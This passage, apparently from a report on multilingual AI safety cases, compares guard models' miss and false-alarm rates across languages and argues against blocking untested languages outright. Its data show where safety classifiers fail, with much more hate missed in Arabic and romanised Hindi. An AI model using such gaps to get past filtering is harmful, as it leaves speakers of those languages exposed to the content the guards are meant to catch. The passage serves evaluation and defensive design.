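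Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) makes the widest claim, that its guard covers 119 languages and dialects. Nearly half of the guard's training data is in Chinese or English, and the team translated the original material into 15 other languages. For the remaining languages, the guard depends on what its base model had already learned. The report's widest test covers 40 languages and reports results for 30 of them only as an average.

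On that test, the largest version scored 92.1 in English and averaged 83.9 in the 30 grouped languages when requests that the guard labels "controversial" were counted as unsafe. If an operator treats those requests as safe, the scores fall to 74.8 and 43.9. A setting chosen to reduce false alarms in English could therefore remove much of the protection in other languages.

Claiming that a guard covers languages absent from its training relies on the transfer argument again. *CREST* (2025) makes this argument explicitly for a guard trained on 13 languages and meant to cover 100. As with the main model, the claim has to be supported by results from the other languages.

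In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published an independent test of Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard in 11 languages, all of which PolyGuard officially covers. Native speakers wrote or checked the test cases. Some were hateful statements without slurs or swearing, and others were harmless statements that resembled hate, such as replies condemning it. The table gives the share of each type that the guards got wrong in five of the languages.

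| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 63.5% | 4.3% |
| Polish | 31.1% | 18.6% | 63.9% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi (romanised) | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Both guards flagged the fewest harmless statements in romanised Hindi because they flagged fewer statements of every kind, including hateful ones. Someone who saw only the false alarm rates would think the guards worked best for Hindi speakers. In Arabic, PolyGuard had its highest false alarm rate and also missed far more hate than in English.

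The differences between languages are too large to ignore, although the rates don't apply directly to an assistant's traffic. The harmless statements were deliberately difficult, and the guards were built to judge requests to an assistant rather than hateful posts. The three researchers also have ties to a company that develops moderation systems, though they didn't test its products and they released their code and results.

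Developers sometimes exclude romanised text on purpose. The translation instructions for the training data in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) required Hindi to be written in its native script, never in Latin letters. This keeps the data tidy but leaves out a form of Hindi that many people type. The project also holds back 10 to 70 percent of the data in each language, with the largest shares in the lowest-resource languages, to measure how well the guard generalises.

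For African languages, UbuntuGuard gives further evidence. Abdullahi and colleagues measured how well guards judged whether a conversation broke a set of rules.

| Guard | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

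Qwen3Guard's score fell by half when the conversations changed language. PolyGuard's scores barely moved, but they were low throughout, and it missed violations most often in English. Fixed rules help explain the weak English scores, as they do for Llama Guard 3.

A company that sees heavy use in Hausa might do better with a small guard trained on Hausa than with a large one that officially covers 119 languages. Azime and colleagues trained a guard with 270 million parameters on their own African-language data, and it was competitive with guards up to 30 times its size. However, their test prompts came from the same process as the training data, which favours their guard.

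### The objection that blocking shuts people out

Blocking untested languages does the most harm to people who speak no tested language. If a system blocks Yoruba, someone who also speaks English can switch to English, and an attacker can use translation software, but someone who speaks only Yoruba loses the service. They may turn to a product with weaker safeguards and end up less safe than before.

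Language limits may also need a legal justification. Kanepajs and colleagues note that Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds of language, and that state institutions are legally required to be linguistically inclusive. A public body that offered an assistant in some languages and blocked others might therefore have to justify the choice. As of 2024, they knew of no documented case of a developer blocking a language entirely, though developers had restricted image generation and singing.

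Defenders of blocking can answer that unsafe access isn't equal access. Kanepajs and colleagues similarly argue that weaker safety standards in some languages could also violate Article 21. A Yoruba speaker who gets dangerous medical advice has not benefited from being included. But this reply is strongest where a wrong answer could cause serious harm, and it does little to justify refusing to translate a letter or suggest a recipe.

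It also assumes the block is temporary. A developer that blocks a language and never tests it is permanently excluding that language because of a lack of evidence that it could fix. Since a first test is cheap, the developer should include a date for it in the safety case and name who will pay native speakers to check the results.

On balance, a complete block is hard to defend for a general assistant, because restricting only high-risk functions prevents more harm for each useful answer lost. The notice explaining the restriction should be in the user's own language, and people should be able to report mistakes by the language identifier. For platforms, Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them, instead of acting automatically. That is practical for appeals and serious cases, but not for every message.

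### Changes that call for new evidence

The company should list in the safety case the changes that will reopen it, because the people who make those changes may not know that a claim depends on what they are changing.

| Change | What it undermines | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new language in the interface | The assumption that few people use that language | Run the full text tests before launch, and test images and voice or keep them off |
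| A new input type | Any claim that the tests cover the whole product | Work through the image or voice checks in each language offered |
| A stronger base model | All unsafe-response rates, and any argument that the model is too weak in a language to be dangerous | Repeat the full tests in the seven languages and the short test in the rest |
| A changed guard model | All results for the finished product | Measure misses and false alarms by language and script |

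Adding a language to the interface is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. But menus in Yoruba encourage people to write in Yoruba, and most will assume that someone has tested the model in that language. The team that translates the menus should need approval from the team that owns the safety case.

A better guard model can also make protection more uneven across languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well guards ranked hateful statements above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score in nine languages rose from 0.65 with the smallest Qwen3Guard to 0.81 with the 8-billion-parameter version. The score in Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and the score in romanised Hindi stayed at 0.54.

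*MrGuard* (2025) measures the share of prompts that get the same label in English and in another language. This simple measure could serve as a first check after such a change. A sudden fall would show that something has gone wrong, but a high score is weaker evidence because a guard that flags every message would also score perfectly.

These repeat tests have to be large enough to detect a difference. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the usual error rate is 10 percent, about 200 cases per language give an 80 percent chance of detecting one language that is 10 points worse, and that detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. These sample sizes apply separately to misses and false alarms, and to each script the company wants to compare.
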